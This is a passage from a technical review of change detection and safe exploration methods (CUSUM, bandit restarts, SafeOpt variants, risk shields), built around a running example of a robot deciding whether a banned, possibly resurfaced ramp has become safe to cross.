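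*Learning Where to Look* (Huang, Gerogiannis and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same limit with a simpler method for separate data streams. The method uses each observation's log-likelihood ratio as the reward for UCB, a standard bandit algorithm. UCB restarts at short intervals, because otherwise it would settle on one stream before the change and rarely sample the others. In simulations with ten streams, of which two changed slightly and one changed a lot, the method detected the change sooner than sampling the streams in turn. It also beat a greedy rule that stayed with one stream until the evidence of a change there ran out, and so could get stuck on a stream that had changed only slightly.

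Suppose the robot's two streams are the ramp and a strip of floor at the foot of the ramp. The crew's new coating extends a little way onto the strip, so the slip readings there shift by 0.1 standard deviations. A reading from the strip gives 0.005 nats of information and crossing the ramp gives more than 40 times as much, so an algorithm that selects the most informative action will choose the ramp. UCB also tries every stream at least once after each restart. In Huang and colleagues' settings, with a mean of 10,000 observations before a false alarm, UCB would restart every 18 observations. If each trip counts as one observation, the robot would fall on the worn surface at least 81 times a year.

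### A budget for costly observations

Some designs do take into account that observations can be costly. Lubenia and Banerjee (2025), in *Quickest Change Detection with Cost-Constrained Experiment Design*, consider a battery-powered guard system with a cheap motion sensor and an expensive video camera. The designer sets a cap on the share of time the camera may run before a change. The detector keeps one running score:

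1. It starts with the camera and adds up log-likelihood ratios as CUSUM does.
2. If the score falls below zero, it switches to the motion sensor.
3. It goes back to the camera when the motion sensor's evidence has brought the score up to zero, or after a set number of readings.
4. It raises an alarm when the score passes the threshold, which can happen only while the camera is running.

The score tends to fall before a change, so the camera is mostly off, and tends to rise afterward, so the camera stays on. The average detection delay is longer than with the camera always running, but the difference stays bounded as the threshold rises.

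If crossings replace the camera, the cap limits falls but doesn't prevent them. A cap of 1% of trips allows 73 crossings and about 15 falls a year. The cap also has to be above zero, which rules out a strict ban. The design works better if a human inspection replaces the camera and the strip at the foot of the ramp replaces the motion sensor. A run of good readings from the strip would then trigger an inspection of the ramp, and the robot would stay off it.

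When the most informative action is forbidden, the designer can use the most informative permitted action instead, and the delay formula then uses that action's divergence. With 20 readings a day from the strip, detection at a threshold of 9.2 takes about 1,840 readings, or 92 days. The best probing schedule took six months and caused 34 falls, so harmless readings can be a better choice than probing the ramp, even though each one provides weaker evidence.

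But if no permitted action shows the change, the largest remaining divergence is zero and the formula gives an infinite delay, as in the two warehouses. Veeravalli and colleagues have to assume that at least one available action reveals each possible change. A ban can make this assumption false by removing the only action that reveals a particular change.

### Evidence from permitted actions

The strip is useful only because the crew happened to coat it too. Any method that learns about a forbidden action from permitted ones needs a similar link between them.

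An agent may be able to detect a change in an action it never takes if the same cause also changes the actions it does take. Mukherjee and Maillard (2019), in *Distribution-dependent and Time-uniform Bounds for Piecewise i.i.d Bandits*, assume that when anything changes, the average reward of every action changes. Their example is a trial of several treatments against a virus. If the virus mutates, its response to all of them changes at once, so doctors can notice the mutation from the treatments they are already giving. Mukherjee and Maillard call extra forced exploration extremely risky in health care, and their two algorithms do without it. Under their assumption, the algorithms' regret grows only logarithmically when the changes and the differences between actions are large enough. Besson and colleagues point out that an algorithm with such low regret can't also be the best possible when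 one action may improve while the others stay the same.

Damp air that makes every floor in the warehouse slippery would be a common cause, and the robot could learn from the aisles that the damp had cleared. But a crew that cleans the aisles and leaves the ramp alone would produce the same data. Even if the ramp does change with the aisles, it need not change in the same direction. A new floor wax could improve grip on level ground and reduce it on slopes.

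Similarity between actions is a more specific link. In DAL's version with features, the designer can choose any covering set that represents all the independent combinations of features, so the set can leave out the ramp if permitted routes cover the same features. Suppose a route's value depends only on how many metres of level floor and of slope it has. Two permitted routes with different proportions of each are enough to detect a change in the value of a metre of slope, on the ramp or anywhere else.

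Another version of DAL assumes that similar actions have similar rewards. A similar assumption can be made about fall probabilities. Suppose the fall probability differs by at most 0.04 between slopes that differ by one degree, both before and after the change. If the ramp's fall probability drops from 0.2 to 0.001, then the fall probability of any permitted slope within 1.2 degrees of the ramp's must drop by at least half as much.

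In both versions, resurfacing only the banned ramp breaks the link between that ramp and the other slopes. A metre of slope on the ramp is then no longer like a metre elsewhere, and the permitted routes show no change. If the crew instead resurfaces the other slopes and skips the banned ramp because nobody uses it, the permitted routes give strong evidence of an improvement even though the ramp has not changed.

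An agent can also monitor how well its ordinary behaviour is working. Madhusudanarao and Singh (2026) do this in *Logarithmic Regret via Passive Change Detection in Piecewise-Stationary Self-Tuning Regulation* for a controller meant to keep a machine's output at zero. While the controller's settings are right, only random disturbances remain in the output. The output varies more after the machine changes because the old settings no longer fit. The detector averages recent squared outputs and raises an alarm when the average is too far above its normal level. It needs no probes between alarms, and for a fixed number of changes, regret grows only logarithmically with time.

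Madhusudanarao and Singh contrast this with bandits, where an action can change unobserved while the agent isn't choosing it. Their guarantee also excludes any change that leaves the old settings ideal, because the output then looks the same as before. Passive monitoring detects changes that make the agent's current behaviour work worse, so, like MORPHIN's test on total reward, it would miss an improvement to the ramp. It would raise an alarm if a lift on the long way broke, even though the lift has nothing to do with the ramp's surface.

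### Evidence from outside the agent's record

The two-warehouse argument doesn't apply to a sensor on the ramp, because the sensor's readings differ between the two warehouses. With one reading a minute and a shift of one standard deviation, the sensor detects the change in about 18 minutes, while daily crossings take six weeks. This assumes that the quantity it measures rises and falls with the robot's safety on the whole ramp. If the crew patches only the panel with the sensor on it, the readings will match those from a new surface, but the robot will still slip two metres further up.

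Simulated falls hurt nobody, but a simulator cannot detect whether the ramp has changed, because somebody has to enter the surface's grip. With the old grip figure, a million simulated crossings will produce about 200,000 falls whether or not the crew has been. With a new figure taken from the aisles, the result depends on the ramp being like the aisles, and running more crossings does not make that assumption safer. Once there is a real grip measurement from the ramp, a simulator can help by converting it into an estimated fall probability for a loaded robot.

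Other agents may cross the ramp when this one doesn't. Within a fleet, this helps only if the ban doesn't apply to every robot. A thousand robots that share one table of forbidden actions, like the one Shperberg and colleagues tested, make no crossings. If the operator exempts some of them, the fleet can collect 43 crossings in a day after the crew has visited. Each crossing before the visit is as risky as ever, but an exempted robot bears the risk instead of this one.

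Data from a different kind of machine can mislead in a less obvious way. Suppose a forklift with wide rubber tyres crosses the ramp every day and slips about once in a thousand crossings on either surface, so its crossings provide no evidence about which surface is there. A detector set up with the robot's slip rates would still count each crossing without a slip as 0.22 nats in favour of a new surface, and it would raise an alarm after 42 of them.

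A human inspector can look for the new surface, measure its grip and read the maintenance records. Suppose the inspector passes 98% of good ramps and 2% of worn ones. A pass then multiplies the odds of a new surface by 49, which is about as much evidence as 18 crossings without a fall. If the probability of a new surface was 1% before the inspection, a pass raises it to 33%, still far below the 95.5% at which a crossing is worth trying. A pass from a second, independent inspector would raise it to 96%. But the second pass would add no evidence if both inspectors relied on the same work order and it named the wrong ramp.

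## Whether a detected change makes the forbidden action safe

Suppose a detector has raised an alarm and the operator has to decide about the ramp. The operator can easily read too much into the alarm, because three claims can sound alike even though they amount to rejecting different hypotheses.

| Claim | Hypothesis to reject | For the ramp |
|---|---|---|
| The data have changed | Readings still follow the old distribution, f₀ | The grip sensor's readings look as they did when the ban began |
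| The environment has changed | Dynamics, rewards and safety costs are all as they were | Nobody has altered the warehouse |
| The forbidden action is now safe | Its risk is at or above the limit | The fall probability p is still 0.01 or more |

A change detector tests only whether the data has changed, which can happen while the environment stays the same. For example, Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Testing stationarity and change point detection in reinforcement learning* that a detector that monitors states and rewards together may react to a change in the agent's own policy.

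The environment can also change without making the ramp safe. A broken lift doesn't affect the ramp's surface, and more wear makes the surface worse. If the crew patches the worst part of the ramp and p falls from 0.2 to 0.1, the alarm is correct, but a crossing still loses 9 on average. Rejecting p = 0.2 doesn't establish that p is below 0.01, which it must be for the ramp to be safe.

An alarm gives the operator a reason to doubt old data. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats detection as a sign that past experience should be used with caution, and leaves the decision about how to adapt for a later step. But an operator who doubts the record of falls no longer knows the fall probability, and can't assume it is low.

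### How likely the ramp is to be safe after an alarm

Suppose real changes come on one day in 1,000. The detector examines each day separately, catches 95% of real changes, and gives a false alarm on 1% of unchanged days. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a real change after an alarm is

(0.001 × 0.95) / (0.001 × 0.95 + 0.999 × 0.01) = 0.087

In 100,000 days, the environment changes on 100 days, and the detector catches 95 of those changes. It also raises 999 false alarms on the 99,900 days without a change. Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms, or 8.7%, are real.

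If half of the real changes make the ramp safe, the probability that it is safe after an alarm is about 4.3%. The alarm is strong evidence, since it raises this probability 87-fold from 0.05%. But a crossing is worth trying only if the probability is above about 95.5%. At 4.3%, a crossing loses about 18 on average, assuming the ramp is still worn if it isn't safe.

A second alarm from an independent detector with the same error rates raises the probability of a real change to 90% and the probability that the ramp is safe to 45%, because each alarm multiplies the odds of a change by 0.95/0.01, or 95. This assumes that the second detector has only a 1% chance of a false alarm on a day when the first has one, but two sensors that share a power supply could easily fail together. In the table, the detectors still catch real changes independently, except in the last row, where the second detector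 copies the first.

| Chance that the second detector repeats a false alarm | Probability of a real change after both alarms | Probability that the ramp is safe |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 90.0% | 45.0% |
| 10% | 47.5% | 23.7% |
| 50% | 15.3% | 7.7% |
| 100% (exact copy) | 8.7% | 4.3% |

More alarms of this kind cannot raise the probability of safety above 50%. The detectors respond equally to changes that make the ramp safe and changes that don't, so the alarms don't show which kind occurred. A third independent alarm raises the probability of a change to 99.9%, but the probability of safety only to 49.9%. For the same reason, raising CUSUM's threshold to 16.9 is enough to justify a crossing only if almost every real change is a resurfacing.

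To raise the probability that the ramp is safe above 50%, the operator needs evidence that differs between safe and unsafe ramps. Suppose the inspector from the earlier example is just as accurate at spotting any unsafe ramp. If the inspector passes the ramp after one alarm, the probability that it is safe rises from 4.3% to 69%, more than it would after a second alarm. A second independent pass raises it to 99%.

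### From detecting a change to measuring it

*Diagnose, Recover, Certify* separates detecting a change from deciding whether to use a policy adapted to it. Its agent controls a machine in which one actuator, such as a joint motor, may have lost power without affecting the current task. The agent first makes short test movements to find the faulty actuator. It then estimates how much power remains and adjusts its policies for possible future tasks. For each task, it uses the adjusted policy only if a cautious estimate of the return is high enough, and otherwise uses a fallback.

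The cautious estimate is

L = predicted return − √((1 − α)/α) × standard deviation of the prediction

where α is the acceptable probability that the true return is lower than L. With α = 0.05, the agent subtracts 4.36 standard deviations. Suppose a robot predicts that a crossing is worth 0.9, and the long way is worth 0. If the standard deviation is 0.1, L is 0.46 and the robot may cross. If it is 0.3, L is −0.41 and the robot takes the long way, although its best guess is the same.

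Detecting a fault helps only if the agent can also work out the right correction. In the experiments, detection rate was a poor predictor of return. On a simulated one-legged robot, two methods each detected 98.5% of the faults, but their returns were 0.994 and 0.892. On a four-legged robot, an adapted version of Gopalan and colleagues' detector found 6% of the faults, compared with 55.5% for the paper's own method, but it earned a slightly higher return.

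In one comparison of eight methods, the certificates were wrong 15% to 21% of the time, depending on the method, and the paper's own method had the lowest rate. The formula's guarantee holds only if the agent's model of its own uncertainty is accurate. The certificate also concerns return, so to use it for the ramp, the operator would need a similar upper limit on the probability of a fall.

### Testing whether the best policy could have changed

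Li and colleagues try to ignore changes that don't affect what the agent should do, so they test whether the optimal Q-function is constant over time. This function gives the expected total reward, with later rewards discounted, for taking an action in a given state and acting optimally afterwards. The best policy picks the action with the highest value, so the policy can't change unless the function does.

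If the dynamics and rewards are constant, the value of every fixed policy is provably constant too. It follows that the optimal Q-function is constant, and therefore so is the best policy. These implications hold whether or not the agent behaves consistently. Testing directly whether the best policy has changed would be even more relevant, but it is statistically difficult because small errors in estimated values can switch the preferred action.

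The test uses data that have already been collected, and works as follows:

1. It considers each possible change time, except those too close to either end of the record.
2. It estimates the optimal Q-function once from the data before that time and once from the data after it.
3. It measures how far apart the two estimates are, using either the average difference over the states and actions in the data or the largest difference anywhere. It gives less weight to times near the ends.
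4. It takes the largest result over all the possible change times.
5. It simulates how large this number would be by chance if nothing had changed, by multiplying the estimation errors by random numbers many times. If few simulated results are as large as the real one, it declares a change.

Li and colleagues look for the latest change by starting with a short window of recent data and extending it backwards until the test first rejects the hypothesis of no change. The agent then learns only from data after that point. In simulations where each change reversed the effect of the actions, the agent earned much more reward this way than by learning from all the data, and usually more than with Alegre and colleagues' method. In another simulation, with a change at time 25, the estimated change times clustered around time 30, and the test gave too many false alarms when its window began exactly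 at the change.

The test still detects changes that give no reason to lift the ban. If the ramp wears further and p rises from 0.2 to 0.4, the value of a crossing falls from −19 to −39. This changes the optimal Q-function, but the long way is still the best route.

The test also needs data on the forbidden action. Li and colleagues assume that the policy that collected the data covers the best policy well enough. This holds, for example, if the collecting policy follows the best policy but chooses at random with a probability of at most 1 − γ², where γ is the discount factor (about 10% for γ = 0.95). A banned robot's data don't meet this assumption after the resurfacing, because the best policy then takes the ramp and the robot never does.

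The researchers applied the test to the 2018 Intern Health Study, which followed medical interns in the United States for 26 weeks. Each week, an app sent each intern suggestions for physical activity with a probability of one in four. The reward was the average daily step count. Interns might get used to the messages or tired of them, so a policy that worked early on could stop working. The researchers learned policies from the first 22 weeks and used the last four to estimate how well each policy would do.

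| Specialty | Interns | Change found | Daily steps, data since the latest change | Daily steps, all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency medicine | 141 | Yes | 8,237 | 8,108 |
| Paediatrics | 211 | Yes, probably two | 7,883 | 7,925 |
| Family practice | 125 | No | 8,063 | 8,063 |

These figures are for γ = 0.9. With γ = 0.95, the gain in emergency medicine grows from 129 steps to 168, and the loss in paediatrics from 42 to 112. In paediatrics, conditions after the latest change seem to have resembled those before an earlier one, so the discarded data would still have been useful. For a gate, the record of falls may therefore still apply even after a correctly detected change.

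### Significant shifts

For bandits, Suk and Kpotufe (2021), in *Tracking Most Significant Arm Switches in Bandits*, go further and count a change only if it leaves the agent with no good action. They call an action safe as long as it has not fallen too far behind the best one. With K actions and rewards between 0 and 1, an action stops being safe once there is a stretch of n rounds over which

total shortfall from the best action ≥ √(K × n)

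A significant shift happens when every action has failed this test at some point since the last shift. The agent needs to start exploring again only then. This definition ignores changes in inferior actions that stay inferior, and brief changes in which action is best. If an environment has 50 changes and two are significant, the main term in the regret bound is about a fifth of what it would be in a bound based on all 50.

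On the 0-to-1 scale from the UCRL2 example, the worn ramp is worth 0.8 and the long way 0.99, so the ramp fails the test after 56 trips. If the ramp gets more slippery, the long way stays safe and there is no significant shift, which is the correct result for a gate. But after the resurfacing, the ramp is worth 0.999, and the long way falls behind by only 0.009 per trip. The long way then takes about 24,700 trips, or 3.4 years, to fail the test too. The delay is this long because the penalty for a fall is so large that the time saved on each trip is a tiny fraction of the scale.

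A significant shift can also happen when the ramp hasn't changed. If the lift on the long way breaks and the reward for each trip that way is now −30, the worn ramp, at −19, becomes the better route. The long way fails the test after 166 trips, or about eight days, and the agent starts exploring again. For Suk and Kpotufe, "safe" means low regret, so the worn ramp now counts as the safer choice, even though the robot still falls on one in five ramp crossings.

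Their algorithm doesn't know when the shifts happen, so it regularly retries actions it has eliminated. It schedules these replays at random, with short ones more frequent than long ones. Over the first year's 7,300 trips, it would schedule about 120 of the shortest replays, each about two trips long. With the routes chosen at random, these replays alone would cause about 24 falls on the worn ramp. *Non-Stationary Lipschitz Bandits* (2025) extends the idea to a continuous range of actions, such as every possible speed on the ramp. Like the earlier algorithm, it defines safety by regret and relies on replays.

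In *Tracking Most Significant Shifts in Infinite-Armed Bandits*, Suk and Kim (2025) study an agent that can always try new actions. They restart it when its total shortfall from the maximum reward grows too large. A large shortfall indicates a change only if the agent would have done well in a fixed environment, so a poor learner could trigger a restart even without a change. In their setting, only falling rewards make the problem harder. The gate has to detect when a rejected action has improved, but an agent with an endless supply of new actions doesn't need to notice this.

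### Estimating whether a restart would pay

Nonaka, Ambrozak and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, ask whether the agent would gain by learning again. Their adaptive restart uses three totals, each over a window as long as the agent took to learn at first: the reward while it was learning (r_L), the reward now (r_C) and the best reward so far (r_B). If n windows remain, the agent restarts when

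n × r_C < r_L + (n − 1) × r_B

The left side is the expected reward without a restart. The right side assumes the agent spends one window learning and then returns to its best past performance. Suppose an agent earned 60 per window while learning, has earned 100 at best, and now earns 90. With five windows left, it expects 450 without a restart and 460 with one, so it restarts. With three left, it expects 270 without a restart and 260 with one, so it continues without restarting.

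In two kinds of simulated environment with five runs each, this rule reduced regret by 45% and 74% compared with scheduled restarts. Those figures also include the effect of partial restarts, which raise each value estimate only as much as the largest possible change in the environment would justify. A partial restart could keep the robot off the ramp if the operator knows that p can't have changed by more than 0.05, because the estimate would rise only from −19 to −14. If p could have changed by 0.2, the estimate rises to +1 and the robot crosses. Nonaka and colleagues acknowledge that designers often won't know this limit.

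They also acknowledge that the adaptive rule misses any change that doesn't reduce the agent's rate of reward, so it would miss the resurfacing, as MORPHIN's test would. The broken lift would make a restart look attractive, but the predicted recovery is based on the time when the lift worked. Relearning can't achieve that recovery if no safe route is as quick as the old one.

### When the reward leaves out the harm

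All these tests for relevance measure reward. So far the ramp's reward has included the full harm of a fall, but an operator may have banned the ramp because the reward leaves out that harm. Suppose the robot's reward counts only delivery time. A crossing saves 1 and a fall delays the robot by 2, while the remaining 98 of the fall's harm is damage to whatever lies below. The worn ramp is then worth 0.6 to the robot and the resurfaced one 0.998, compared with 0 for the long way.

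Judged by this reward, the ramp was the best route all along, so the resurfacing doesn't change the best policy and there is no significant shift. If people start walking underneath, the harm from a fall rises sharply, but every reward stays the same. A test based on reward could not detect this change even with unlimited data on crossings. A learner that explored after an unrelated alarm would find that the ramp earns a high reward, but its data would not show why the ramp is forbidden.

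The Intern Health Study has a milder version of this problem. Li and colleagues worry that too many messages could overburden interns and lead them to delete the app or leave the study. Step counts don't measure annoyance directly, so a test based on step counts could miss a change in how much the messages bother interns.

Adding the harm to the reward only partly solves the problem. As the broken lift shows, a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh the harm, and the best action may still exceed the safety limit. A separate safety cost, like the one in Tomashevskiy's model, prevents gains from offsetting the harm. The operator could apply a test like Li and colleagues' to that cost, but the test would also react if the ramp became more dangerous.

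The gate must test the hypothesis that the fall probability p is at least 0.01, and open only when the evidence rejects it. Suk and Kpotufe's idea of ignoring changes that don't affect the decision still applies, but with the safety limit in place of regret. A change counts only once an upper confidence limit on p drops below 0.01. If the harm depends on who is underneath, the 0.01 limit has to change too, and the operator needs records of injuries, damage and near misses, which a log of delivery times does not contain.

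## Retrying the action in stages after an alarm

The robot eventually has to cross the ramp to get an upper confidence limit on the ramp's fall probability. The operator can limit the harm by keeping the first trials short, slow and few, and by expanding what the robot may do only as far as the results justify. Several designs for machines in changing conditions already work this way. When they detect a change, they first confine the machine to behaviour that should be safe whatever has happened, then allow other behaviour again only as evidence supports it.

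### Growing a safe set

Many of these designs build on SafeOpt, an algorithm that Yanan Sui and colleagues published in 2015. It searches for a machine's best settings, such as controller gains, while avoiding settings that break a safety limit. In *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016), Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig extended it to handle several safety limits separate from performance and tested it on a quadrotor.

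The algorithm models each safety measurement with a Gaussian process. This is a statistical model that gives every setting a an estimate μ(a) and a standard deviation σ(a), on the assumption that similar settings have similar results. The standard deviation is small near settings the machine has tried and grows with distance from them. The lower confidence bound is

l(a) = μ(a) − β × σ(a)

where a larger β means more caution. If the safety limit is at zero, a setting with a positive bound is probably safe. SafeOpt starts from a few settings that somebody already knows to be safe. It adds a new setting a′ when the set contains a setting a with

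l(a) − L × distance(a, a′) ≥ 0

where L is the most that the measurement can change per unit of distance. Among the safe settings that might be the best or might enlarge the set, it tries the most uncertain one next.

Suppose the setting is the robot's speed on the ramp, the measurement is its grip margin (the friction available minus the friction it uses), and L is 2 per metre per second. If the lower bound on the margin is 0.3 at 0.2 metres per second, every speed up to 0.35 joins the safe set. A trial at 0.35 gives a bound of 0.2, which extends the set to 0.45. A trial at 0.45 gives a bound of 0.02, which extends it only to 0.46.

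Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that, with high probability, their algorithm never tries an unsafe setting. The proof requires a known limit on how irregular the measured function can be, and a β calculated from that limit. In *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*, Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues (2026) report that most practical applications instead set β to a constant such as 2 or 3. This often invalidates the guarantee, although the machine may still behave cautiously. One group they cite had safety violations because its model's smoothness settings were wrong.

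SafeOpt also reaches only settings connected to the starting set by a chain of small, safe steps. No such chain connects the long route with the ramp, because there are no routes in between. The robot therefore needs a safe starting point on the ramp itself, such as crawling up without a load, and somebody has to vouch that it is safe.

### Going back to a backup after a change

SafeOpt takes for granted that a safe setting stays safe. Holzapfel, Brunzema and Trimpe (2024), in *Event-Triggered Safe Bayesian Optimization on Quadcopters*, dropped this assumption in an early algorithm for changing conditions, Event-Triggered SafeOpt or ETSO. It explores with SafeOpt for a fixed number of rounds and then uses the best safe setting it has found. During both phases it compares each result with the model's prediction, and it raises an alarm when

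|measured performance − μ(a)| > √ρ × (σ(a) + σₙ)

where σₙ is the standard deviation of the measurement noise and ρ grows with the logarithm of time since the last reset. If nothing has changed, all the prediction errors stay below this threshold with high probability. In practice, Holzapfel and colleagues multiply σ(a) by ¾ and σₙ by ¼, because the proven threshold grows large enough to miss real changes.

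After an alarm, ETSO does the following:

1. It returns to a backup controller, which is usually robust but performs less well.
2. It measures the backup's performance under the new conditions and sets a new safety limit relative to it.
3. It deletes its data, except for this measurement and the one that raised the alarm.
4. It starts exploring again from the backup.

The experiments used a small quadcopter flying a figure eight, with four controller gains to tune. Partway through, Holzapfel and colleagues weakened the quadcopter's inner control loop, multiplying its gains by 0.65 in simulation and by 0.40 on the real machine.

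| Algorithm | Crashes in simulation | Crashes on the real quadcopter |
|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, exploring throughout | 50 of 50 | 2 of 10 |
| SafeOpt, exploring for a fixed time | 0 of 50 | 2 of 10 |
| ETSO | 0 of 50 | 0 of 10 |

The simulation clearly shows that exploring with an outdated safe set is dangerous. The hardware result is weaker, since ten runs without a crash are still compatible with a crash rate of up to 26% at 95% confidence. ETSO also didn't reset when the flight path changed from a figure eight to an hourglass, a harmless change that hardly affected performance.

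ETSO's safety proof assumes that the backup controller, and settings close to it, are safe in every condition the machine may meet. It also assumes that the trigger detects every change that matters, and that the settings in use when a change happens don't cause a failure before the machine can retreat. This second assumption excludes much of the danger, because it means the first round after a change will go well enough, and it is hard to check in advance. While ETSO explores, it picks uncertain settings by design, so σ(a) is large and the trigger is at its least sensitive.

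### Letting evidence of safety expire

In *Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel*, Li, Zagorowska and colleagues (2024) point out that a trigger may fail to respond to a change. Their algorithm, TVSafeOpt, has no trigger. It keeps a range of plausible values for each setting's safety margin, and at every time step it moves both ends of the range outward by the most the margin could have changed in that step. New measurements narrow the range. A setting stays in the safe set only while the bottom of its range is above the limit by at least one step's maximum change.

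Suppose the bottom of the range for a setting's margin is 0.5 and the margin can change by 0.05 a day. Without new measurements, the setting leaves the safe set on the tenth day. If the safe set becomes empty, the algorithm stops.

In a simulated station with three gas compressors, TVSafeOpt's safe sets contained 73.9% fewer unsafe settings than SafeOpt's. But they covered 40.0% less of the truly safe region, and the algorithm's total regret was 74.9% higher. Its guarantee also requires a known limit on how fast change happens. Stenger and colleagues conclude that modelling change over time can work better when such knowledge is available, and that methods that detect changes and reset are promising when it isn't.

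TVSafeOpt is a poor fit for an overnight resurfacing. Even if the new surface is measured perfectly, its fall probability of 0.001 is only 0.009 below the limit of 0.01. If the operator allows for a change of 0.01 a day, far less than the actual overnight change of 0.199, the algorithm will never count the ramp as safe.

### When a banned action may have become safe

Both algorithms mainly guard against safe settings becoming dangerous. If ETSO misses a change, the quadcopter may crash, while a false alarm only makes it repeat some exploration. With a ban, the robot loses 0.9 per trip if a change is missed, but a false alarm can lead to falls.

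The retreat to a backup is still useful here because it lets an alarm prompt new tests of the ramp without permitting the robot to use it freely. After an alarm, a robot using this design takes the long way. It tests the ramp starting from the crawl that somebody has vouched for, and extends its safe set there only when measurements show that the trials are going well. If the alarm was false, the grip margin on the first slow trial should reveal the worn surface.

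Deleting old data is also less dangerous here than in agents that restart after an alarm. Holzapfel and colleagues choose the model's starting values so that a setting without relevant data can't count as safe. UCRL2 instead treats an untried action as promising, so after a reset it would cross the worn ramp over 1,100 times. In TVSafeOpt, old records of falls gradually lose their weight, but the passage of time only makes the ramp's safety unknown and never adds the ramp to the safe set.

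However, neither algorithm would detect the resurfacing, because results on the long way don't change. The alarm has to come from an outside source, such as the grip sensor or a work order.

An improvement also gives the robot more time than a new danger does. The SafeAdapt-RefineCBF algorithm, from *Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly* (Tonkens, Kojima and colleagues, 2026), calculates the set of states from which a robot can stay safe indefinitely, even under the worst disturbance it expects. After a change that may reduce safety, such as a new obstacle or stronger wind, the algorithm shrinks this set until every remaining state is safe, and only then lets it grow. After an improvement, the old set is still safe, so the algorithm doesn't need to shrink it first. Similarly, the long way remains safe after the resurfacing, so the robot can keep using it for as long as the trials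 take. The calculation requires a model of the robot's dynamics and a sensor that measures the change itself, which an alarm alone doesn't provide.

### Tightening limits before a change arrives

Some recent methods forecast changes and become more cautious in advance. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, compares how fast conditions are expected to change with how fast the agent can adapt. A neural network summarises recent experience as a point in an abstract space, and another forecasts where this point will be a short time later. The distance between the two points is the expected shift, A. The agent's capacity, C, comes from past shifts after which its safety violations soon returned to a tolerable level. If the ratio A/C exceeds 1, the method lowers the highest risk it allows:

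allowed risk = normal limit − λ × (A/C − 1)

With a normal limit of 0.2, λ = 0.1 and a ratio of 1.5, the allowed risk is 0.15. A shield replaces any action whose risk exceeds the limit with the least risky permitted action, or with a cautious fallback if no action is permitted. The method can also penalise risky actions during training.

Tomashevskiy tested the method on a simulated car merging onto a motorway. The traffic conditions had a 50% chance of switching at every step. The table shows the share of steps with a safety violation, averaged over ten runs.

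| Method | First 1,000 steps after a switch | Worst 1,000 steps | Steps 3,000 to 5,000 after a switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety mechanism | 6.9% | 8.4% | 7.0% |
| Training penalty only | 5.6% | 4.2% | 6.0% |
| Shield only | 5.1% | 3.4% | 3.1% |
| Both | 4.4% | 5.4% | 4.0% |

The combined method had the lowest rate soon after a switch, but the shield alone did better on the other two measures. The difference between them in the first column is well within the margin of error. It is also hard to judge recovery from these columns, because about 500 further switches occur in any 1,000 steps. Two rows give the worst 1,000 steps a lower violation rate than an average 1,000 steps, which is impossible under the paper's definitions. The paper doesn't report how well the car did its task overall. The results suggest that the shield helps, but they don't support much else.

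Two related papers by Tomashevskiy report larger effects in the same simulator. In *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, the car forecasts traffic conditions and accepts a manoeuvre only if it keeps enough distance under every condition that is plausible given the forecast. When conditions had a 30% chance of changing between episodes, the collision rate was 17.5% without a safety layer, 6.7% with a fixed constraint and 0.21% with the full method. The reward rose slightly, although the car's smallest distance to other vehicles shrank.

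The other method adds a safety budget and divides it over the remaining steps. Tomashevskiy found an average of 165 violations per run without constraints, 4.8 with fixed constraints and 1.6 with adaptive ones. The reward fell from 178 without constraints to 119 with fixed ones and 110 with adaptive ones. But this agent read the traffic conditions directly from the simulator, so the experiment didn't test whether it could detect them.

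These methods lift the extra caution once the forecast is calm again, without retrying the actions they had excluded. This is reasonable for a car that can calculate its collision risk from visible gaps and speeds. A robot at the foot of the ramp can't calculate its fall probability that way, so it should not be allowed back on the ramp just because the forecast is calm.

### How many clean crossings are enough

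If the fall probability on the ramp equals the limit of 0.01, the robot completes n crossings without a fall with probability 0.99ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the fall probability is below the limit, the operator needs enough crossings without a fall to make 0.99ⁿ at most 0.05. This takes 299 crossings, or 15 days at 20 trips a day. A limit of 0.001 would take 2,995 crossings.

| Fall probability | First 10 all clean | First 50 all clean | All 299 clean |
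|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (worn) | 11% | 0.001% | almost never |
| 0.05 (partly repaired) | 60% | 8% | 0.00002% |
| 0.01 (at the limit) | 90% | 61% | 5% |
| 0.001 (resurfaced) | 99% | 95% | 74% |

Ten clean crossings give some evidence against the worn surface but hardly any against a partial repair. If the ramp could only be worn or resurfaced, 11 clean crossings would raise the probability that it is safe from 69% to above the 95.5% at which a crossing is worth trying. The robot needs another 288 crossings because the ramp may be only partly repaired.

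If the ramp is still worn, a trial that stops at the first fall has about one fall, after five crossings on average, for a total loss of 95. The trial would also reject 26% of resurfaced ramps, because a fall can still happen somewhere in the 299 crossings. The operator can instead plan for 473 crossings and allow one fall, which gives the same 95% confidence and passes 92% of resurfaced ramps. This has to be the plan from the start, because extending a 299-crossing trial only after a fall raises the chance of passing a ramp at the limit from 5% to 7.6%.

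The calculation also assumes that crossings are independent and that the ramp doesn't change during the trial. A trial of 299 crossings over 15 dry days provides no evidence about crossings on wet days. If falls depend mostly on the weather, the trial provides closer to 15 independent observations than 299.

A long trial can also leave the operator with outdated data on the usual route. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) addresses a similar problem by alternating between SafeOpt and the standard-of-care policy, so that the calibration data don't all come from the distant past. The robot could alternate between the ramp and the long way, which would double the length of the trial to 30 days.

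### Slow trials, reversible trials and human approval

Crossing slowly and without a load reduces the loss from a fall. If a fall at crawling speed has a loss of 2 instead of 100, a trial started by a false alarm loses about 2. But slow crossings measure the fall probability only at low speed, so to draw conclusions about full speed, the operator has to assume a limit on how much the probability rises with speed. If it rises by at most 0.005 between half and full speed, the robot must show a probability below 0.005 at half speed, which takes 598 crossings without a fall.

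A continuous measurement such as the grip margin is much more informative than a record of falls, because it shows how close the robot came to slipping on each crossing. Berkenkamp and colleagues used continuous measurements to apply what they learned at one flying speed to another. Their model treats results as related when both the controller settings and the speeds are similar. The robot could use the same method to increase its speed in small steps, provided that grip doesn't suddenly fail above some speed.

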